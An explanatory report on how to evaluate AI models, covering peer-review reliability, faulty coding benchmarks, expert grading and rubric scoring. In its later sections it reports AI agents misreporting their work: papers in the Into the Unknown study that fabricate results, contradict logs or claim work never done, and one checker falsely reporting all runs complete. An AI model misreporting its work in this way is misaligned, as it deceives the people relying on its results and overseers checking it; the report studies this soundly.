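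Some people took the study as proof that peer review is arbitrary. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) replied that the applications were too alike to support that conclusion, since they came from roughly the top 18% of submissions. They analysed 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, covering the full range of quality. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 for the NIH applications and 0.37 for the others. Averaging three reviewers' scores raised this to 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only about the best 70% of applications, their estimates of reliability fell to zero.

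Their demonstration exaggerates the effect somewhat, because they picked the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring. But a rough calculation supports their argument. If quality follows a bell curve and a funder could pick exactly the best 18% of applications, a reliability of 0.34 across all applications would fall to about 0.10 among those picked. Pier and colleagues' estimate of zero is compatible with that, because its 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.14.

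Erosheva and colleagues are therefore right that the study does not show NIH review to be arbitrary. But reviewers who reliably separate strong applications from weak ones may still be little help in choosing among the strong ones. Someone comparing the best AI models could face the same problem if the models' outputs also fall in a narrow range of quality.

Reliability can also be low when nobody has removed the weak applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers' scores were closest together at the Foundation Dam, where they differed from the application's average by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Yet Dam also had the lowest reliability, 0.18 for a single review, because its applications all got similar scores. Testers who report only that their judges usually agree to within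 a point may also have unreliable scores.

More judges would make scores more reliable, but funders would need many of them. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, mostly of medium to high quality. Three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and it would take twelve to reach 0.5. Scores for the investigator were the most reliable, perhaps because reviewers can count earlier grants and publications. A judge of AI reports could likewise get reliable scores by counting citations, without learning much about the reports' quality.

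Some evidence suggests that the very best work stands out. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants in which review scores predicted later success among the top 2%, but hardly predicted it between the top 2% and the top 20%. Exceptional proposals may be so much better than the rest that panels can recognise them. Alternatively, famous scientists may get both higher scores and more citations because they are famous.

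### Two committees, one pile of papers

Funders rarely send the same applications to two full panels, but the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submitted papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

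| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Same figure if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. Some of this disagreement was harmless. The people in charge of the disputed papers told Beygelzimer and colleagues in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed.

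Agreement was much worse on which papers were outstanding. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", and only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about one. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 selections outright. The organisers also considered whether a paper would interest a wide audience, so these choices were not purely about quality. But the pattern is what we would expect from restriction of range. Split decisions were 35% less common than chance would produce at the conference's actual standard for acceptance, but only 8% less common when counting just the papers chosen for talks and spotlights.

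Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variance in the 2014 review scores came from opinions that all of a paper's reviewers shared, and half from individual reviewers' opinions. Seven years later, they compared the scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. The correlation was 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted ones, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

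They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This may be too harsh, because the conference chose papers largely by these scores. The accepted papers therefore had a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation between scores and citations. Citations are also a noisy measure of quality. Still, the scores would have been little help in picking the most influential of the accepted papers.

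Some AI developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences as evidence that their systems can do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the NeurIPS experiments as a reason not to rely on such evidence, and add that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. In the 2021 experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, a developer who submitted ten such papers would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted.

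### Broken items and false ceilings

Automated tests avoid the noise of human judgement because they give the same result every time, but that result can be consistently wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects, checks models' patches with the projects' own tests. Developers wrote each test with one particular fix in mind, so it can reject a different patch that works equally well.

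In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They had inspected 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and found 14 invalid. A later audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, examined 27.6% of the benchmark, concentrating on tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might score only about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the leading models were already close to that limit.

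A model can score above the ceiling if its patch happens to match the details that a faulty test requires. The projects are public, so the model may match those details because it saw the original fix in training. Near the top, a higher score may therefore reflect better recall of training data instead of greater skill.

Faulty tasks account for a much larger share of a strong model's failures than of a weak model's. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. A model that solves half of the valid tasks will fail 58% of the benchmark, and most of those failures will be on valid tasks. A model that solves 98% of the valid tasks will fail about 18% of the benchmark, but nine in ten of those failures will be on faulty tasks, so anyone who looks through them for the model's weaknesses will mostly find broken tasks.

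OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while experienced software engineers, five per task, found 249.

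Some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete patches, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. If every broken task had instead rejected correct solutions, no model should have scored much above 70%. Lenient tests also hide differences between models, because a careful model and a careless one both pass. Replacing the tests with people wouldn't settle every case either, since maintainers sometimes reject patches that their own project once merged.

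### Brilliance on two tasks in a hundred

Even with sound tasks and careful judges, an average can hide a large but rare difference. Suppose model B's reports are just like A's, except that on 2% of tasks B has a brilliant idea that makes its report three points better. A client with one of those tasks would care a lot about the difference, but it raises B's average by only 0.06 points. With the judge from the first example, whose errors have an SD of 0.75, testers would need about 3,200 strong reports from each model to detect that difference in averages.

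Counting outstanding reports would work better. If only marks at least two points above the usual one count, about 2.4% of B's reports and 0.7% of A's will qualify, and about 760 reports from each model will be enough to tell the models apart. This assumes that the judge recognises brilliant reports. If the judge recognises only 30% of them and marks the rest as ordinary, the comparison will need more than 5,000 reports from each model. Judges may well find it harder to agree on brilliant work, since even AI judges agree less with one another as the quality of the work rises.

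Choosing better tasks helps more than either. If testers found tasks on which B has its brilliant idea 20% of the time instead of 2%, and the judge recognised it, about 40 reports from each model would be enough.

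## Grading by experts

All these sample sizes depend on judges who can recognise a brilliant report. The obvious candidates are people who do the same work for a living, but "expert grading" can mean a consultant skimming an answer for ten minutes or a scientist spending days on a paper in their own narrow field.

### Who grades, and under what conditions

Testers first have to decide who is expert enough. A qualification shows that someone knows a field, but the faults in strong work are often specific to one project or one market. An economics professor might approve a report on the Polish dairy trade that a cheese importer in Warsaw would know is wrong.

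How much an expert can check also depends on the time allowed. With twenty minutes, an expert mostly learns how well the report reads, while a whole day leaves time to rerun an analysis or search for a missing paper. Wen and colleagues gave their judges only three minutes for each answer.

Testers also have to decide whether to use blinding, which means hiding from graders who produced each output. Graders who know that a report came from an AI model may mark it down because they dislike AI, or mark it up because they expected worse. Deleting the model's name is easy, but graders who use the model every day may still recognise its style.

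The last precaution is a baseline of human work that other professionals have already accepted. Suppose experts accept 40% of a model's reports. The model may be poor, or the experts may be hard to please. If testers slip in some reports by respected professionals and the experts accept 45% of those, the model is close to professional standard, but if they accept 95%, it is far behind.

### Patches that pass the tests

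METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, compared expert grading with automated software tests in its *Research Update* (2025). Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and it passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. They then read 15 of its patches, checking the documentation and code quality as well as whether the code worked, and judged that none was ready to go into the project. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes more work on average, about a third of the average time a human had taken to do a task from scratch.

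Zero out of 15 is hard to interpret, though, because the graders did not maintain either project, knew that an AI had written the patches, and did not grade any human patches in the same way.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that dealt with all three problems. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's bugs. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the same projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

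The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated the other 32% as a measure of how noisy such decisions are and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

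The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches but never accept a bad one. If they accept one bad patch in ten, a raw score of 34% means that about 41% of the patches were good, not the 50% that the adjustment gives. The 68% acceptance rate for good patches is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. But even with a baseline of 55%, the average gap would still be about 16 points, by a rough calculation from METR's figures.

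The gap could shrink further without METR's assumption that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 bugs, and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, published the month before, had found many more faulty tests. If many failing patches were good, METR's maintainer scores for the models were too low.

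METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. Better instructions might prevent many of the maintainers' complaints, so METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference depended heavily on which models METR included.

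Expert grading can help people choose between models that score about the same on tests. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 bugs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in style and maintainability.

### Grading by people who have answered the same question

A maintainer knows the project but may never have thought about a particular bug. Kirgis and colleagues found graders who had spent months on the same question the AI received. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an AI agent receives the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the findings or remember them from training.

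Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's internal weights. The second's was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credit for experiments and full web access.

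The authors gave the agent's two papers scores of 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6. The agent did all the engineering well, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and its literature reviews impressed both graders. But it had little sense of what publishable research requires, and it tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the work, it added caveats instead of looking for a better experiment.

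The agent also gave up on ideas early and never went back to them. On the second question, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Both runs used less than half of the $3,000, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, because the agent gradually stopped following instructions it had acknowledged at the start.

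Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Most of the same failures appeared, but this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost no money left for writing the paper.

Viet Nguyen's grading of the second paper shows what such graders can notice. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". Nguyen also named the earlier papers that already contained most of the claimed contribution, and pointed out that the agent's detector did much worse on real data than on artificial data (0.60 against 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5).

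A careful outside reviewer might have noticed the leap in logic, but it is much harder for an outsider to notice what a paper lacks. People who have worked on a question for months know which datasets exist and which promising ideas fail. Both authors saw that the agent's first hypotheses were close to their own early ones, so they could tell it had stopped where they had carried on. An ordinary conference reviewer has a few hours and often works in a neighbouring field, which helps explain why two NeurIPS committees can disagree so often.

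Kirgis and colleagues raise most of the following objections to the method. They studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some graders also co-wrote the study, and the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near.

Graders' attachment to their own methods would matter most if an agent found a better one that they had missed, which did not happen here. The graders complained mostly about strange data choices, unsupported conclusions and unreadable prose, and the agent's own AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. This bias is therefore unlikely to have changed these two verdicts, though it could easily change the verdict on a stronger paper.

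A harder problem is the lack of a human baseline. The original authors had months, and we don't know what score a good researcher would get after six days on someone else's question. It might also be 2. Testers could find out by asking researchers from another group to try, then giving the original authors both papers without labels. We also can't tell from two clear rejections whether these graders could distinguish a sound paper from a brilliant one. Testing that will require stronger agents, and Anthropic has released several better models since.

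### EuroExec

Kirgis and colleagues had a few experts study two papers closely. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) instead had 47 experts grade answers to 413 questions. The questions describe problems in European business that the experts had faced in their own work, such as a decision about German staff that requires consulting a works council. The expert who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover.

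Six AI models answered every question, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against the checklist and ranked the six answers. Each expert needed about five hours per question, or fifty minutes per answer. The whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. For 33 of the questions, the question's author also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind along with the rest.

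Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 and met at least 60% of the checklist.

| Answers by | Questions solved | Average score out of 5 | Checklist met | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% | 22.5% |
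| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 42.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% | 5.7% |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that even the best models fall well short of professional standards. But the experts' scores suggest a much smaller gap, about 0.2 points out of 5 between the human answers and Fable 5's. Most of the difference in solve rates comes from the checklists, which gave the humans two advantages. First, the people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Second, before a question could enter the benchmark, its author had to keep rewriting it until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average. This took about thirty attempts per question, and no human answer had to pass a similar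 filter.

The rankings favour the humans too, although the graders had also worked through the checklist. A fairer baseline would come from experts who answered other people's questions without seeing the checklists. Calling these people experts may also overstate their experience. The project chose them by CV and interview and required first-hand experience in their field, but based their pay on rates for early-career professionals.

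EuroExec is stronger evidence about how the models rank than about how far they are from humans. Two experts' scores for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29, about as low as the reliability of a single reviewer's score for an NIH grant application. But the experts' errors largely averaged out over hundreds of questions, and about 100 questions would have been enough to separate every model from the one ranked just below it. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient ranked the models in nearly the same order.

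The models' ranking is least certain at the top. The ten harshest graders rated Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 almost equally, and Fable 5 fell to second place on the hundred hardest questions. Someone looking for brilliant answers to hard questions would care most about how the top models compare.

### Borrowing the Olympiad's judges

Testers can avoid recruiting graders if an institution already marks the same kind of work. In July 2025, the official coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, marked solutions by an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini under the same rules they used for pupils. The model scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, but it had hired three former medallists to mark the solutions.

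The official marking has advantages. The coordinators had no stake in the result and followed a marking scheme meant for humans. Everyone could also tell how good the score was, since only 67 of the 630 contestants won gold that year. Former medallists may be just as competent, but OpenAI chose and instructed them itself.

However, the marks did not distinguish between the two models, because each solved five problems completely and failed the sixth. The marks also could not reflect brilliance, because a correct but clumsy proof earns the same seven points as an elegant one. The Olympiad has a special prize for exceptionally elegant solutions but seldom awards it.

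A proof of a few pages, with an agreed marking scheme, is fairly easy to check compared with a business plan. Few kinds of work have an established grading system like this. The nearest equivalent for research papers is peer review, which is noisy, and a company's internal reports usually have no equivalent.

### What users and staff think

Most opinions about AI models come from people who use them at work. They may know their field as well as any hired grader, but they see few outputs, know which model they are using, and seldom compare it with anything. Their impressions are a weaker form of expert evidence, and METR has shown that users can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

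In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). They were judging only time, so the trial does not show that they misjudged the quality of the code. But one of the most common reasons people give for preferring a model is that it saves them time, and in this trial a similar belief was false.

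METR (2026) has since published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. So developers who felt faster in early 2026 were probably right, but the trial could not measure by how much.

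Developers' impressions were also somewhat useful for predicting where AI would help. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

AI companies now use the impressions of their own staff as evidence about what new models can do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work by February 2026. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. This sample is so small that even if all 16 had agreed, up to about 17% of similar employees might think otherwise, at 95% confidence. The respondents also work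 together and have probably heard one another's opinions.

Another survey shows how hard such answers are to use. In March 2026, the median answer from Anthropic's staff was that AI had multiplied their output by four. In April, the company wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks, that the acceleration of its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. The two figures measure different things, since progress also depends on computing power, but under a rule of thumb Kwa cites, a fourfold gain in researchers' output would speed up progress about 2.1 times. Anthropic's lower figure therefore suggests that it discounted its employees' answers. Kwa estimates, starting from the amount of code the employees produced, that coding agents multiplied researchers' output by about 2.5.

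Outside testers do not always provide an independent check. In an assessment included in the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on one test, in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

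METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic more closely, using staff surveys, about fifteen interviews and internal performance data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot evaluate it.

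*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a more careful use of experts from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In a test of biological risk, teams worked on scientific scenarios with the model's help, and specialists graded their reports. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Days of work saved have no fixed maximum, so this measure could still separate models that all score at the top of a ten-point scale. But the graders had to imagine how long the work would take without AI, and developers in METR's study got a similar question wrong about tasks they had just finished.

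The graders' descriptions of the model's faults are probably more reliable. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and exaggerated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the improvement looks modest but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Cost, and the limits of expertise

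Experts can separate models that differ clearly in quality, including some that automated tests rank equal. At EuroExec's pace of fifty minutes per answer, two experts grading six models on a hundred questions would need about 1,000 hours in total. But fifty minutes is not enough to check a forty-page report. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two models took 114 strong reports from each. If each report takes a day to check, one expert would need 228 working days, and by then the developers would probably have replaced both models.

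Shadow evaluations reduce shallow checking, but each one needs an unpublished paper and authors willing to give days of their time. Testers could use them only after less demanding grading has narrowed the choice to two or three models.

Expert grading has a more basic limit once a model becomes as good as its graders. EuroExec's human answers solved 92.4% of the questions, so a model that matched them could improve by less than eight percentage points. Brilliant and careful answers would both count as "solved", though graders could still rank the brilliant answer first if they recognised it as brilliant.

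Graders don't need to be more capable than the model if they have information it lacks. In a shadow evaluation, the graders know how their own attempts at the problem turned out, and a company can give a model a problem it has already solved in private. This advantage lasts only until the model goes beyond the known answer. The graders are then in much the same position as the commentators who saw move 37, and may need weeks to work out whether the new idea is a mistake.

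## Splitting a judgement into rubric items

An expert who gives a forty-page report a single mark has to weigh dozens of strengths and faults against one another. A rubric splits that judgement into a list of criteria, or items, which the judge marks one at a time. EuroExec's checklists of five to ten points were short rubrics, and many newer benchmarks use much longer ones.

### Building a rubric and marking a report

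Suppose a warehouse company wants a short report on why so many of its staff resign and what it should do about it. The rubric's author starts by listing what a good report should contain and which mistakes are likely. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for writing these items. Each item should test one thing, overlap with no other item and have a clear yes-or-no answer. It should also contain whatever the judge needs to know, so "names Ottawa as the capital of Canada" is better than "names the capital of Canada". As a rule of thumb, a model should fail about half the items.

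Next, the rubric's author gives each item a weight. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights from −5 to +5. Items with negative weights describe faults and subtract points. A weight of 4 or 5 in either direction makes an item mandatory, and the rest are optional. Poor weights can ruin a sensible list of items. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a decision-memo rubric that awards five points for the correct filename and one for the right recommendation.

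The judge then marks each item 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The score is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Here is one imaginary report on the warehouse.

| Item | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the resignation rate for each of the last three years | +3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compares it with the rate at similar companies, naming a source | +2 | 0.5 | 1 |
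| Uses evidence from people who have already left | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends a specific action and estimates its cost | +4 | 1 | 4 |
| Considers at least two possible causes | +2 | 1 | 2 |
| Makes claims about pay without a source | −4 | 0.5 | −2 |

The report earns 8 of 16 possible points, or 50%. If the judge could only answer yes or no, and answered no where it now answers "partly", the report would earn 9 points, or 56%. The score would rise because the report would no longer lose anything for sourcing only some of its claims about pay.

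The judge can answer each of these questions without deciding how good the report is. Finding three resignation rates takes a minute, different people can mark different items, and anyone who disagrees with the score can trace the disagreement to a particular mark. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that superficial features can easily sway a judge who gives only one overall score.

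But the rubric's author still has to make the hard judgement in advance, by deciding what to look for and how much it matters. The third item is there only because the author knew that a survey of current staff would miss everyone who had resigned.

### Who writes the items, and how fine they should be

Three benchmarks of long written work show how much rubrics differ. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 kinds of professional task, such as summarising a lawsuit from its court filings. Specialists spent more than ten hours writing the rubric for that task. To grade an output, one AI model extracts what it contains on each rubric item, and a second model compares this with a human expert's version.

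ResearchRubrics has 101 research questions, on topics from business planning to consumer advice. One person drafts each question and its rubric items, a second sends them back for revision until satisfied, and a third makes the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. Sharma and colleagues use "experts" to mean people with a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks. These people worked only on subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

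*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 101 rubric items to every report. For each of its 50 tasks, a specialist also writes guidance on what a sound report would contain.

| | ExpertLongBench | ResearchRubrics | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the items | Specialists wrote or validated them | Technically trained people who knew the subject | A panel of system developers and academic reviewers |
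| Number of items | 5 to 41 per kind of task | 20 to 43 per question | The same 101 for every report |
| Mark for each item | Match with a human expert's version | Two or three levels | 1 to 10 |
| Agreement | 0.81 to 0.89 between two AI judges | 0.72 to 0.76 between AI judges and people, with two levels | Correlation of 0.75 between AI judges and specialists |

The benchmarks measure agreement with different statistics, so the figures can't show which one has the best rubrics. Comparisons within each benchmark are more informative. In ResearchRubrics, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when judges could also answer "partly", partly because it is harder to agree on three options than on two. Adding short examples to the items raised agreement by one to three points. Having an AI model rewrite the items with extra detail lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.56, so longer items are not necessarily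 clearer.

Han and colleagues tested whether finer items help by comparing five AI judges' scores for 45 reports with those of human specialists. The average correlation was 0.64 when the judges gave a single overall score, 0.67 when they scored a few broad dimensions, and 0.62 when they used the detailed items. These differences are small for 45 reports, but they give no sign that splitting the judgement helped by itself. Adding the specialists' guidance on what to look for to the detailed items raised the correlation to 0.75. Two human specialists had a correlation of 0.81 with each other.

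Items also need to test whether the content is right. In ExpertLongBench, which tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o, the outputs covered more than 67% of the items, but the best model scored only 26.8 out of 100 for matching the experts' content. A judge who only checked whether each topic was mentioned would have greatly overrated these models.

Newer models still have room to improve on rubrics. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* lists a highest score of 56.1% on 130 research tasks with 9,287 expert-written criteria. Each task comes from a published review article that the model is not allowed to consult, and the model earns credit by rediscovering the article's findings. It would earn nothing for an important finding that the article had missed.

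### Into the Unknown

In shadow evaluations, researchers grade an AI agent's paper after reading it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead asked scientists to state their conditions before any agent started work. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past posts at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One asks how much noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate on real hardware before its answer becomes wrong. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory like this one, with no single number to improve.

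Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' conditions into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. One condition originally required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the top result requires a substantial speed-up on at least four of the five, with at most half the usual number of measurements.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, and each had to submit a paper, its code and the logs of its experiments. The agents could see every condition in advance. They had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete. The rubrics cover three conditions:

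1. Integrity: the paper contains nothing fabricated or unverifiable, and its results match the logs.
2. Completeness: the agent has supplied all the required files and records.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

For each condition *k*, the judge calculates the share of items passed:

*p*ₖ = items passed / all items for condition *k*

A submission is valid only if *p*₁ = *p*₂ = *p*₃ = 1, so one failed item is enough to sink it.

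| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Completeness and sufficiency items passed | Papers passing integrity, out of 15 | Valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
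| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90, the paper did not match the code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Some of these failures may not have been deliberate. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, but gave it an incomplete list. The program reported that 41 out of 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never run.

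Many failures were partly administrative. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the tests, were missing or inadequate. Only 83 missed the scientific targets. The other 52 failed for different reasons, such as departing from the required method or explaining the results poorly.

An all-or-nothing formula also magnifies grading errors. If a rubric has 50 items and the judge wrongly fails 2% of the satisfied ones, a perfect paper will pass only 36% of the time. To reduce such errors, the AI judge marked each submission four times and passed an item only if at least three of the marks agreed. Lee and colleagues also recalculated the results, requiring only 90% of the items for each condition. GPT-6 Astra then passed integrity on 13 papers, completeness on eight and sufficiency on four. Six of the nine agents still passed integrity on none, so a slightly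 harsh formula can't explain most of the failures.

The scientists broadly confirmed the verdicts. They read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written which paper, and the AI judge agreed with all 41 of their points about whether the papers had met their goals. But the three did not include the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which also judged its own papers.

Even a valid paper would show only that an agent had met the scientist's standard. The formula gives a paper a 1 whether it barely satisfies every condition or transforms its field.

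### Twelve models and fourteen requirements

Item scores can still be useful when every output fails. *Into the Unknown* reports that agents with no valid papers passed between 44% and 84% of the completeness and sufficiency items. Item scores can also vary this way across successive models, as one researcher showed in 2026 by giving a single task to 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6.

The task was to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, a small image classifier identifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each searches ahead for its best move. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct implementation and counted how many each model met in three attempts.

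GPT-3 soon got lost. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly but made conceptual errors elsewhere, and GPT-4 Turbo often left the difficult parts as empty placeholders. o1 was the first model to build a genuine search and debate, which it did in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

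The number of requirements that models met rose over the roughly three years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, but nearly all the models before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment. Judging them only on whether they reproduced it would miss this progress and make the ability seem to have appeared suddenly.

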